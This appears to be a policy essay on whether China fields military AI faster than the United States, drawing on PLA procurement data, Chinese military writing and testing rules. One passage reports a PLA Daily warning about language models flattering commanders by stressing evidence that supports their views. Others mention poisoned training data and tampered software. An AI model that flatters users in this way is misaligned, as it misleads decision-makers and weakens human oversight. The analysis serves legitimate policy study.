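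States have sometimes hurried because a rival was succeeding. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. They also cite the first atomic bomb test, which went ahead although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and they attribute this partly to American uncertainty about German progress. The test is a poor example of contagion, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier and the physicists had already calculated that such a fire was very unlikely. In both cases Americans were reacting to a rival's actual or possible progress, not to its carelessness. Such reactions could still start a race to the bottom, because a country that fears falling behind has a reason to cut tests however its rival got ahead.

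Militaries also cut tests without pressure from a rival. The programme developing the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later contributed to a fatal crash. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

American policy since 2025 only loosely fits the idea that one rival's cuts to testing lead the other to cut too. President Trump complained about competitors' lax oversight, but Hegseth justified the staff cuts at DOT&E by calling some of its work redundant, and he might well have made them even if China had tested its systems thoroughly. Nobody seems to have shown that either military dropped a particular trial because it believed the other had.

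## Whether China is fielding military AI faster

The case for lighter American testing starts from the belief that China gets military AI to its troops sooner. "Sooner" can mean that China fields a given kind of system at an earlier date, or that it takes less time to go from an idea to a fielded system. If China starts work on a drone swarm in 2025 and fields it in 2027, while the United States starts in 2020 and fields its own in 2026, China takes a third of the time but fields its swarm a year later. The crew of an American ship cares about the fielding dates and how many drones China has, but development time is a better guide to who will be ahead in ten years.

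### From a research paper to a unit

Most of the public evidence about Chinese military AI concerns the stages before fielding. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 research papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. Such documents are good evidence of laboratory research, but they reveal almost nothing about which systems the military has fielded.

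If the PLA asks companies to bid for a drone, some office wants it and has a budget. If the PLA announces a winner, a company has agreed to supply the drone. A demonstration shows that the drone can work at least once, in conditions its maker chose. A parade shows that the army has something to display and wants foreigners to see it. Exercises are better evidence because soldiers have to operate the drone, but armies choose which footage to release. Fielding takes more than any of these, because the army needs trained crews, spare parts, and enough drones that a unit can plan to fight with them.

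Outsiders can rarely follow one system through all these stages, but robot dogs come fairly close. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs, according to DroneXL (2025). In August 2026, 21 months later, the PLA's news site, China Military Online, published footage of soldiers training with robot dogs and drones (*Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training*, 2026). Nothing public links those robots to the 2024 request, and a viewer can't tell whether a robot dog is finding its own way or a soldier is steering it by remote control.

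Secrecy also hides successes. The PLA may have fielded systems that no outsider has seen, so finding no evidence of them is only weak evidence that it has fielded none.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

The most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers translated the requests with a language model, then read a large share of them and concentrated on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

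The PLA wanted software to combine satellite, drone and sonar data and pick out ships and submarines. It also wanted software to track satellites, help missiles tell targets from background clutter, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 km). It requested deepfake generators and programs to predict unrest from news and social media. Many requests were mundane, such as tide forecasts and cameras for the gates of bases. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the requests emphasized countering American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. They also think the PLA wants decision aids partly because it does not trust its own officers' judgment.

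The PLA published these requests largely to attract commercial companies that had not worked for it before. Budgets were mostly small, and many contracts allowed only three to six months for delivery. The CSET researchers read this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting widely and expected little from any one project. Many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excluded the newest companies.

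China's six months is a deadline for delivering what is often a prototype, so it isn't directly comparable to the two years the Pentagon took to build its software linking sensors and commanders and deploy it to users around the world. A fairer comparison for the Chinese deadlines is Hegseth's 30-day rule for new commercial models, since that is also a target.

The study found no requests for major weapons, and the researchers largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers, so it can't settle whether China leads in attack drones. It also excludes classified purchases. Above all, Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to products that worked or that units adopted. To illustrate, suppose each of the 9,000 requests was for one system. If half produced a working system and units adopted half of those, the PLA would have gained 2,250 systems. If the share was one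 in ten at each step, it would have gained 90.

### Civilian suppliers

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covered the next stage, signed contracts. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The study analysed 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations from the same two years. About 2,090 of the notices gave a price, for a total of $535.5 million and an average of roughly $256,000.

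Eleven of the top fifteen contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutes, most of them long-standing military suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes, though some probably have ties to the state that they don't advertise.

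The PLA was also buying more AI, though its purchases grew steadily rather than surging. It announced 1,249 AI-related awards between May and December 2024, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023, and their value rose by 12.5%.

The $535.5 million in Chinese awards leaves out secret contracts and every award without a published price, so comparing it with the roughly $5 billion that the United States spent on military AI research in fiscal 2020 does not show that China is far behind. Dividing the awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate either, because the researchers did not match awards to requests and some award notices from early 2023 are missing.

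The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, built a broader argument on this study. Its paper *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a Chinese system designed to buy commercial techniques for the military and then spread them through follow-on contracts and new doctrine. It argues that China's advantage lies in adopting AI at scale, while American bureaucracy stops good prototypes from spreading. The contract data show that civilian companies do win military work in China, but not that their techniques then spread through the military. A $256,000 contract could be the start of a programme for every brigade or just a short trial.

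### The September 2025 parade and drone swarms

At its Victory Day parade in September 2025, China displayed ground robots, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous jets that fly alongside piloted aircraft. In a Foreign Affairs article reproduced by QOSHE as *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), CSET researchers interpreted the display as a message about how the PLA intends to fight.

Sam Bresnick, one of those researchers, was cautious about what the parade proved. State television announcers said the drones used AI, but in an interview with Desmarais for *'AI is the key to global power status'*, Bresnick asked what the AI did. A drone that steers itself to a map reference is far easier to build than one that chooses whom to attack. He gave no weight to videos of robot dogs, because people off-screen might be controlling them. Frank O'Donnell of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network told Desmarais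 that swarm displays look impressive and carry little risk of failure. But he thought they reflected a real strength, the ability of Chinese factories to produce hundreds of drones easily.

The evidence on swarms from 2026 is better. In March, Chinese state television showed the Atlas system going through a whole mission for the first time. Atlas consists of a vehicle that launches the drones, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. According to Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, the state-owned electronics company CETC wrote in September that China was moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment and large-scale application".

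CETC, a leading military supplier, has every reason to promote itself, so its admissions are more useful than its boasts. It considers swarms of identical drones mature, but still sees gaps in combining air, ground and sea drones, keeping mixed swarms working under heavy jamming, spotting small targets against a cluttered background, and adapting tactics to an opponent. It also complained of duplicated projects and hype, and asked for more realistic trials. Chinese drones may therefore fly well as a swarm but cope badly with an enemy who fights back. Liang does not report how many units have Atlas.

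Other displays provide little evidence about fielding. In November 2026, a Chinese team set a world record with a swarm of 116 underwater drones. In *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*, Hively (2026) took this as a sign of geopolitical confidence. Army footage in China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows drones scouting and attacking an unmanned boat. The footage at least shows a military task, but human pilots could have flown all the drones.

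The PLA has studied the drone war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, though there are limits to what it can learn from somebody else's war, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026). Its defences against drones seem unsettled. In November, Chinese brigades were still experimenting with them, and analysts warned that the brigades were duplicating one another's work, according to The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026).

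### Chinese language models in the PLA

The evidence of actual use is somewhat stronger for language models, which the PLA doesn't have to build itself. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' parameters, so the PLA can run copies on its closed networks without asking permission.

Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that the PLA had adopted DeepSeek's models early in 2025, within months of their becoming famous. It thought the PLA was probably using them for intelligence work, because a Chinese contractor claimed to have supplied a DeepSeek-based model. The claim is plausible, though the contractor may have made it to advertise itself. Taiwan News reported that organisations affiliated with the PLA issued about a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek in 2025. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025)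 reports that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support work on its own at 50 km/h. The unveiling does not show that the army bought any.

In November 2026 two US House committees added newer evidence, summarised in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Purchasing records indicated that the PLA had sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. It had also looked into using Chinese models for simulated cyberattacks, medical records and writing software. Much of this evidence concerns what the PLA sought or explored, rather than the use described in the headline. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had also visited the AI company Zhipu several times, most recently in August, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

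The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that an American AI developer found Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If PLA hackers can download such a model on the day it comes out, China hardly needs a fast purchasing system to keep up in cyber operations.

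The Pentagon's mass use of chatbots is better documented than the PLA's. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform intended to bring commercial models to millions of its staff, starting with Google's Gemini, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). More than two million people used the platform in a single week in 2026, according to Graham. No comparable figure for the PLA is public.

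### American combat use and Chinese factories

American commanders have used an AI system, Maven, to help choose targets in the war in Iran. China has not fought a war since 1979, as Bresnick pointed out to Desmarais. Use in combat shows that a system has reached its users, though not that it works well. It also produces operational data, which FPRI lists among the American advantages. That data has limited value, though, because thousands of pictures of Iranian launchers won't do much to help software recognize Chinese warships hiding among fishing boats.

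China's main advantages are in equipment spending and data, which affect what military AI it could field later. Its yearly spending on military equipment has overtaken America's, according to a consultancy's study covered in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That total includes far more than AI, but a country that builds more vehicles and aircraft has more places to install software. Chen (2026), in *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage*, reported that a commission that advises Congress on China thinks Chinese data could also give the country an edge in AI. Factories full of industrial robots produce data that American companies cannot collect from the internet. The commission thought this might help China write better software for military robots, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026).

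Specialists disagree about how much the same evidence shows. The CSET researchers found the breadth and pace of the PLA's experiments remarkable, according to The Decoder. They wrote that China was "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and contrasted this with slow American purchasing, as quoted by Hvylya. They accept that American companies build the best models, but warn that this doesn't guarantee the American military will use AI first. The warning is sound, because a lead of a few months in models disappears if getting one to the troops takes a year.

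Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, thinks reliable information is too scarce for anyone to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI. She sees AI in its unmanned systems but thinks AI-enabled command is a long way off. O'Donnell also thinks China lacks enough advanced chips. In some of its purchase requests, the PLA asked for American-designed chips, which is consistent with that view.

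The Pentagon's assessment is more modest than the speeches about a race. Its latest annual report on Chinese military power is dated December 23, 2025, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025). The report said that American language models led but that the gap narrowed during 2024. It also said, in a passage carried by Small Wars Journal, that China was accelerating its development of military AI. China could be doing so and still be behind in fielding it, and Hegseth wrote a few weeks later that the United States led. Many Chinese military authors also think China is behind.

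Fielding software that finds targets faster also gains China little if permission to fire comes slowly. For *Peace Disease* (2026), Jones, Heginbotham and Byman interviewed military operators from the United States and five Asian and Pacific countries or territories who had dealt with the PLA. They concluded that the PLA could have serious trouble with targets it had not planned for, and that its system of pairing commanders with political officers could slow its reactions. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that some Chinese officers have argued in *PLA Daily* that drone warfare moves too fast for their chain of command, but that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let junior officers decide for themselves.

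### Which side is ahead, by type of system

Public evidence suggests that the United States is ahead in fielding AI that helps commanders choose targets. Americans have used it in a war, while the Chinese evidence consists mainly of requests, plus exercises such as the one at Zhurihe, where AI-assisted guns fired at decoys. The United States also seems to be ahead in everyday use of chatbots, but by less, because Chinese units can install capable models whenever they like. In AI for cyber operations, both sides keep too much secret for outsiders to judge who is ahead.

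The case that China is fielding military AI faster is strongest for drones. China can probably build cheap drones in larger numbers than the United States, and its units may already have more swarm equipment, but nobody has published evidence of how many of them could launch a swarm that finds its own targets. The American Swarm Forge project is experimental, so it doesn't show that the United States has fielded such swarms either. The public evidence on Chinese AI for hunting American submarines consists mostly of requests for such systems.

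This gives some support to hurrying a defence against drones. Such a defence would be urgent even if the Chinese drones were fairly simple, because a few hundred of them could overwhelm a ship's crew. It gives much less support to the argument that the United States should hurry its targeting software because China already has something better.

A Chinese lead in swarms would be fairly clear if the PLA moved from ordering a few prototypes to ordering thousands of the same drone, and began buying spare parts, software updates and operator training for brigades in several regions. Repeated exercises in which ordinary units used the drones against jamming and an opponent free to choose its own tactics would be stronger evidence than another parade. Japanese and Taiwanese forces, who watch the PLA at close range, might also see the drones on routine patrols. Analysts would also need to know when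 American units received a system that does the same job, since a Chinese swarm fielded in 2027 is a lead only if the American one comes later.

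## What Chinese military writers say about unreliable AI

A swarm that Chinese brigades receive in 2027 might still fail under jamming or mistake a fishing boat for a warship. Whether the PLA would field it in that condition depends partly on how seriously its officers take such failures. Chinese officers, engineers and scholars have published a great deal, mostly in Chinese, about how military AI can go wrong. Yet American officials have often assumed that their rivals worry less about this than they do. The National Security Commission on AI suspected that China tested less rigorously, and President Trump complained of competitors' lax oversight.

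### Who wrote the articles

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick read 130 articles on AI and future war that appeared in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022. He concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals that belong to the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

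Bresnick thinks the authors were unlikely to mislead readers deliberately, since they were writing for other Chinese specialists. That makes the articles better evidence than a diplomat's speech, but they are not doctrine. The PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight "intelligentized warfare," its term for warfare centered on AI and autonomous systems, and Bresnick does not claim that these authors influenced the PLA. Civilian authors may not know about the PLA's newest systems, and officers who do are rarely free to describe them.

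Censorship probably hides some criticism, and criticising the PLA openly can damage an author's career, so Bresnick counted recommendations as evidence of weakness too. If an engineer wrote that China should develop better underwater sensors, Bresnick took this to mean that the present ones fall short. This is sensible but may overstate the weaknesses, since engineers everywhere recommend more research in their own field. His search terms may also have skewed the sample. Six of the seven keyword pairs combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which probably brought in more authors worried about accidental war than a search on supply or maintenance would have.

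### Doubts about control and deception

Many of the authors were enthusiastic about AI's future and expected it to bring faster decisions, more precise strikes and eventually fewer soldiers on the battlefield. They trusted the AI of the time much less. Some thought it was fit only for narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and doubted that it could tell combatants from civilians.

Chinese military writers often worried that nobody could explain a neural network's recommendations. If software recommends firing at a truck without giving a reason, an officer can't judge whether it has detected a hidden missile launcher or just an odd shadow. Some writers thought this especially dangerous in nuclear command and early warning. Like the American commissioners, they also expected soldiers to use such systems less effectively or refuse to use them.

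Other authors feared losing control of the systems. They warned that biased or fragile software could raise false alarms, fire on friendly troops or kill civilians, and that officers who relied on it too heavily could escalate a conflict by accident. Most thought AI could make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely, and at least one urged caution in using it. They still appeared to favour developing it, because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. They accepted much of what Danzig and Scharre wrote about shared danger but did not conclude that China should slow down.

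Chinese military writers also discussed adversarial attacks on AI's inputs, training data and algorithms. Some worried that decoys and camouflage would fool China's own sensors, as decoy guns did in the exercise at Zhurihe. They added that a commander may not know whether an enemy has already broken into the network and changed the software since it passed its tests.

### Training data from an army that has not fought

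Several authors worried that China lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons because it has not fought a war for more than forty years. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and simulations take time and money. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the navy still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it, which introduced errors and kept other units from using the data.

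Even a war would not fully solve the problem. Some writers pointed out that battlefield data is hard to label credibly when the enemy uses deception. If a tenth of the training pictures labelled as tanks showed inflatable decoys, the network would learn to attack decoys, and a test with the same labelling errors would count those attacks as successes.

The lack of combat experience also helps explain why the PLA wants AI. According to FPRI (2025), China has turned to AI as a substitute, using elaborate war games and predictive models. But a war game needs data on how troops behave under fire, and the PLA has little recent evidence. Writers in Bresnick's sample proposed using methods that learn from a few examples, as well as simulated data, expert knowledge and help from commercial companies. These might let engineers train a network with less data, but testers would still need realistic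 data to find out whether it worked.

### Complaints about testing

The writers generally agreed that test and evaluation is essential for soldiers to trust AI weapons, and they openly criticized how China did it. Some objected that trials cost too much or could be dangerous. Others wrote that testers can never fully evaluate an autonomous weapon because they can't try it in every possible scenario. No army has solved that problem, so raising it doesn't show that China neglects testing.

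Several authors made the more damaging complaint that China lacked agreed standards for testing intelligent weapons and for collecting and managing the data behind them. Without such standards, a buyer can't fairly compare results from different institutes.

Testing military AI was a fairly new subject in China, so the writers said more about what the country should build than about what it had. They asked for standard sets of test data for AI-enabled missiles, dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, better simulation methods, and standards for drone swarms. Some wanted manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test each part rigorously before the parts were connected. This is sound advice, since the US Navy learned from the Mark 14 torpedo that a fault in one part can hide a fault in another. Bresnick concluded that the lack of robust standards and test resources was among the most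 serious obstacles the writers described.

These articles are strong evidence that some people in China's military establishment pay attention to the risks, but poor evidence of how well it tests its AI. Invented numbers can illustrate the first point. Suppose an American analyst initially sees a 50% chance that the PLA's experts ignore the risks. Suppose also that articles like these would have a 10% chance of appearing if the experts ignored the risks and a 90% chance if they did not. After seeing the articles, the analyst should lower the chance that the experts ignore the risks from 50% to 10%.

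Suppose the analyst also starts with a 50% chance that the PLA tests well. Engineers write about testing whether their army does it well or badly, either because it is part of their work or because they wish it were. If the chance of seeing such articles is 80% when an army tests well and 90% when it tests badly, seeing them should lower the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 47%.

A Chinese analyst would have the same trouble with American publications. The Pentagon has published guidebooks on testing AI, but an analyst who read them would not learn that Hegseth had halved the staff of DOT&E.

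### Both sides think they are behind

Most of the writers in Bresnick's sample thought the United States was ahead in military AI, and several pointed to publicly reported American tests. Researchers at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, which Bresnick thought was perhaps an overstatement. Some prominent Americans, such as Nicolas Chaillan, feared instead that China was ahead or soon would be.

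People in both countries can benefit from warning that their own country is behind. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance, for example, wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, and asked the government to fund the companies that could improve them. He may be right, but he represents companies that would receive the money.

The beliefs matter even if they are wrong. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a country that is somewhat behind and greatly fears losing has the most reason to risk using a half-tested weapon. At most one country can be behind, but if both believe they are, both may take that risk.

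These opinions may have changed, since the articles were written before DeepSeek's models became famous. By January 2026, Hegseth was writing that America led.

### What *PLA Daily* prints about AI

*PLA Daily* reaches a wider audience than specialist journals. It is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and it prints nothing without official permission. Its articles show what the leadership is willing to let officers read, though not what individual officers believe.

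In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Japanese colonel Koichiro Takagi examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI, including 40 on its use in military decisions and 27 on unmanned weapons.

Many of the writers warned that drones could escape their operators' control, that bias in training data could cause malfunctions, and that fighting could move faster than politicians could decide. Some thought chatbots would give more or less random answers on military subjects missing from their training data. Others noted that intercepted messages and reconnaissance pictures arrive without labels and mixed with enemy deception, so methods that work well on internet data may not work in war.

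These writers wanted to press ahead with military AI despite its unreliability. Some expected it to improve commanders' decisions at first, then to draft whole operational plans, and eventually to dominate battlefield decisions. One argument was that AI already outscored most people on tests such as the American bar exam, so it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. This argument is weak because exam candidates don't face an opponent trying to deceive them, as commanders do.

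Another argument is that new forms of warfare may make many of today's military problems irrelevant, much as cars solved the seemingly insoluble problem of manure from London's 300,000 horses in the early twentieth century. That may be true, but it doesn't help an officer decide whether a drone available now is reliable enough to field. Takagi concluded that the PLA was deeply aware of AI's dangers and limits, and knew it might be overestimating the technology.

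In January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote in *PLA Daily* about what would happen if AI became as capable as people. They thought technological gaps between countries would probably lead some to send immature AI weapons into battle, at enormous risk. They advised embracing the technology boldly while staying cautious, which leaves open how much testing is enough.

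### Commanders who decide and machines that execute

On 31 December 2024, another author in the paper proposed that "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. Software would analyse data and suggest actions, but commanders would make the final decisions, partly because nobody can see how the software reaches its conclusions. The author added that AI cannot take responsibility for what it does.

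*PLA Daily* has often repeated that a person must have the last word when AI is used in operations. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim of Aoyama Gakuin University searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number insisting on human authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase comes from the newspaper writing more about AI, since articles mentioning it rose from 967 to 2,513. But the share insisting on human authority also rose, from 4.7% to 6.1%, so the editors did not drop the message as their enthusiasm for AI grew. Lim counted key phrases, which measures how often the newspaper uses an idea but not how seriously units apply it.

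On June 9, 2026, a *PLA Daily* author warned about AI that flatters its users. For example, if a colonel expects the enemy to land in the north and asks a language model to assess the reports, the model may stress whatever supports the colonel's view. The author called this a "severe threat" that could distort intelligence assessments and war games, and confirm choices officers had already made, as Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

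Flattery weakens the protection that human decision-making is supposed to provide, because a commander who hears only agreement isn't checking anything. Testers could measure it by giving a model the same reports twice, noting once that the commander expects a northern landing and once that he expects a southern one, and seeing whether the model's assessment changes.

PLA authors who distrust AI do not always recommend more checking. Later in June, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warned in *PLA Daily* that officers who take the "precision" of AI-aided command too literally risk misjudgements and rigid tactics. But they also told commanders to seize opportunities while the picture was still unclear rather than wait for complete information. In November, an author in the same newspaper wrote that AI had not removed uncertainty from command, only hidden it in every link of the chain. In December, another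 wrote there that human wisdom was irreplaceable in decisions about war.

Between those two articles, *PLA Daily* published a far more confident one by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng. They left strategic judgement to people, but described algorithms that would assess the reliability of each report and filter out unreliable ones before a commander saw them. If an algorithm rated a false report planted by an enemy as reliable, it might filter out the true one. They also described drones and individual soldiers as part of a network that observes and assesses threats without waiting for orders.

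Senior figures also want more automation. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that AI should automate decisions in real time. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and the armed forces, called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. In October a *PLA Daily* article on military AI opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will.

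The PLA could keep its generals firmly in charge and still field lightly tested drones, the kind of system in which China is most likely to be ahead. The phrase "humans plan and AI executes" could describe a commander who approves every strike, or one who marks an area on a map and sends a swarm to hunt for targets there. The paper that uses the phrase leans towards the stricter reading and notes that even missile defences usually leave the final decision to a person. But Lim found that it also discusses letting commanders delegate limited autonomy while keeping the power to intervene.

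Some of the talk about human control is probably meant for foreigners. On March 11, 2026, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran and warned against giving algorithms power over life and death, in remarks the ministry issued in Chinese and English. *PLA Daily*'s editors also know that foreign analysts read the paper. The warnings about poor data and flattering software are harder to explain as publicity, because they draw attention to the PLA's own weaknesses.

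### The Party's command over the army

The Communist Party has its own reason for keeping people in charge. The PLA is the Party's army, and one of its oldest principles is that "the Party commands the gun". The Party controls officers by choosing and promoting them, pairing them with political officers, and punishing them if they disobey. It can't do this to software. A leader who let software decide when to fire would give up some of the control that the Party's power depends on, however well the software worked.

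In 2024, Chinese researchers built an AI "virtual commander" for simulated wars but kept it inside a laboratory at the National Defence University because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, Stephen Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander in a PLA laboratory*. They gave it supreme command in the simulations because too few human commanders were available to take part. Their paper cited the Party's supremacy over the army, according to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*.

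The desire to preserve Party control is a reason to keep humans in command that does not depend on concern for civilians or on what the United States does, so it could persist even if both countries cut other safeguards in a race. But Chinese military writers seldom state it. Lim found that when *PLA Daily* writers defend human command, arguments about the battlefield and responsibility outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to 1. He cautions that an officer can make a political point in professional language.

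The Party's concern with control is also a poor guide to how much the PLA tests its systems. Officials who fear losing command of the army want to know whether a system obeys orders, but they may care less about whether it can recognise a tank in snow. A drone that picks its own target inside an area a loyal general has chosen hardly threatens the Party.

Xi's distrust of his officers might even make him more willing to rely on machines. By early 2026, purges had left only two of the usual seven members on the Central Military Commission: Xi and an officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim, like the CSET researchers, thinks China's leaders may hope AI will make up for weak officers, but he found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders' judgement with software.

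Lim worries more about the data that frightened officers will put into these systems. Software that recommends where to send brigades may rely on their reports of readiness and supplies, and an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong reason to exaggerate. Target-recognition software is less exposed to false reports because it learns mainly from sensors. *PLA Daily* writers often discuss bad data. Lim counted 77 articles in 2025 that linked AI to training data or data quality, up from nine in 2018. One concern was that skewed data could direct fire at secondary targets. The newspaper used the term "data fabrication" in 24 articles in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025.

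None of the articles Lim searched made the connection from the purges to false reports to bad military AI. The writers may not have noticed it, or they may know that they can't publish it. The leadership has seen part of the problem, since disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned units against "fabricated training results". The fear that leads officers to fake training results could also make weapons tests unreliable. An officer who is afraid to report that his brigade is unready may also be afraid to report that a drone his superior favours failed its trials.

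## How the Chinese military tests its weapons

A frightened officer can do less damage when more people have to agree that the drone works. On paper, the PLA requires several people to agree. In February 2022 Xi Jinping signed the "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment" (Grevatt, 2022). The regulations have 56 articles and are the "fundamental rule" for testing, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). The full text does not seem to be public.

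Commentators expected stricter testing under the new rules. A researcher at a Beijing think tank said the rules were mainly meant to let the PLA "make the final decision" on weapons, since it has to use them (Chan, *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*). The Indian news site ThePrint reported that the rules focused on tests in combat conditions and varied terrain.

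Three months earlier, new purchasing rules had come into force. Analysts expected them to bring the PLA weapons "at a faster pace", according to Global Times' *New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries*. So Beijing was trying to buy faster and test more strictly at about the same time, which fits poorly with the idea that China moves fast by testing less. But these announcements in state media don't show what officials did afterwards.

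### From prototype to mass production

The clearest public account of the stages is in *Configuration management* (2022), a military standard from the Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department on tracking changes to a weapon's design. It took effect that September.

Under this standard, the builder of an attack drone first tests its own prototypes against the design. PLA procurement officials then organise a performance appraisal test, in which the builder takes part. If the drone passes a review called state appraisal, the builder can make a small trial batch. The operational test comes next. A second review, called fielding finalisation, then settles the design for mass production. Assessment continues after units receive the drone.

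| Chinese stage | Who runs it | Closest American step |
|---|---|---|
| Performance verification test | Builder | Builder's developmental testing |
| Performance appraisal test | PLA purchasing or contract officials, with the builder | Developmental testing with the programme office |
| State appraisal | PLA purchasing officials review the design for a trial batch | Decision to start low-rate production |
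| Operational test | PLA purchasing or contract officials, with the builder | Operational testing by a separate military agency |
| Fielding finalisation | PLA purchasing officials review the design for mass production | Decision to start full production |
| In-service assessment | Mostly the units that use the weapon | Further testing after fielding |

Both countries follow much the same order, and both allow some production before the operational test. The main difference is who runs that test. A US Department of Defense rule requires each military department to have an independent test agency that reports to the head of the service, and DOT&E monitors from outside the service. Under the Chinese standard, officials from the side buying the weapon organise the operational test. The standard also mentions a body that manages appraisal and finalisation but does not list its members, so it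 is hard to tell how independent the final approval is.

The builder's part in the test may be fairly harmless, since prototypes need repairs. The standard distinguishes the builder from the "test unit" and has the builder comment on the test unit's plans for modifying prototypes. It also requires a special record whenever engineers change the software during a trial.

Some Chinese specialists, however, thought builders were too involved in testing. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), from a research institute in Xi'an, wrote in *Evolution and Enlightenment of the U.S. Military Equipment T&E Theory* that developers and producers were still "important participants" in both developmental and operational tests. They presented the paper ten months after the new regulations took effect. It recommended the American model of independent operational testing, about two and a half years before Hegseth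 halved the staff of DOT&E.

They also wrote that research institutes or manufacturers generally ran the performance tests, mostly in laboratories. Some faults therefore appeared only in the operational test and delayed approval. That is a weakness in the performance tests, but the delays also show that China's operational tests are more than a formality.

Operational testing was fairly new to parts of the Chinese military. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment*, a paper by space engineers, described it as a new requirement that faced great difficulty. Like Yang and colleagues, the engineers looked to American practice for help.

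According to Yang and colleagues, China's armed services and departments built test ranges and instruments separately, which left the country with scattered, incompatible equipment. The United States had the same problem when its ranges multiplied to more than 80 after the Second World War, and in 2003 it set up a centre to coordinate the main ones. China now has a department that manages testing, but its engineers were still asking for better central planning in 2022.

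### Ways around the operational test

The Chinese standard lets some products skip fielding finalisation and go into mass production after state appraisal. The operational test is part of finalisation, so these products might never undergo one. It isn't clear whether small AI drones qualify. If they do, China has a testing gap much like the American one for cheap drones bought through fast routes.

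Officials can also approve production before finalisation. This is a form of concurrency, which means starting to produce or deploy a weapon before its development and testing are finished. The builder must then check whether the early items match the version eventually submitted for approval. Unlike American law on major programmes, the Chinese standard's rule on early production sets no ceiling, though the 2022 regulations may contain one.

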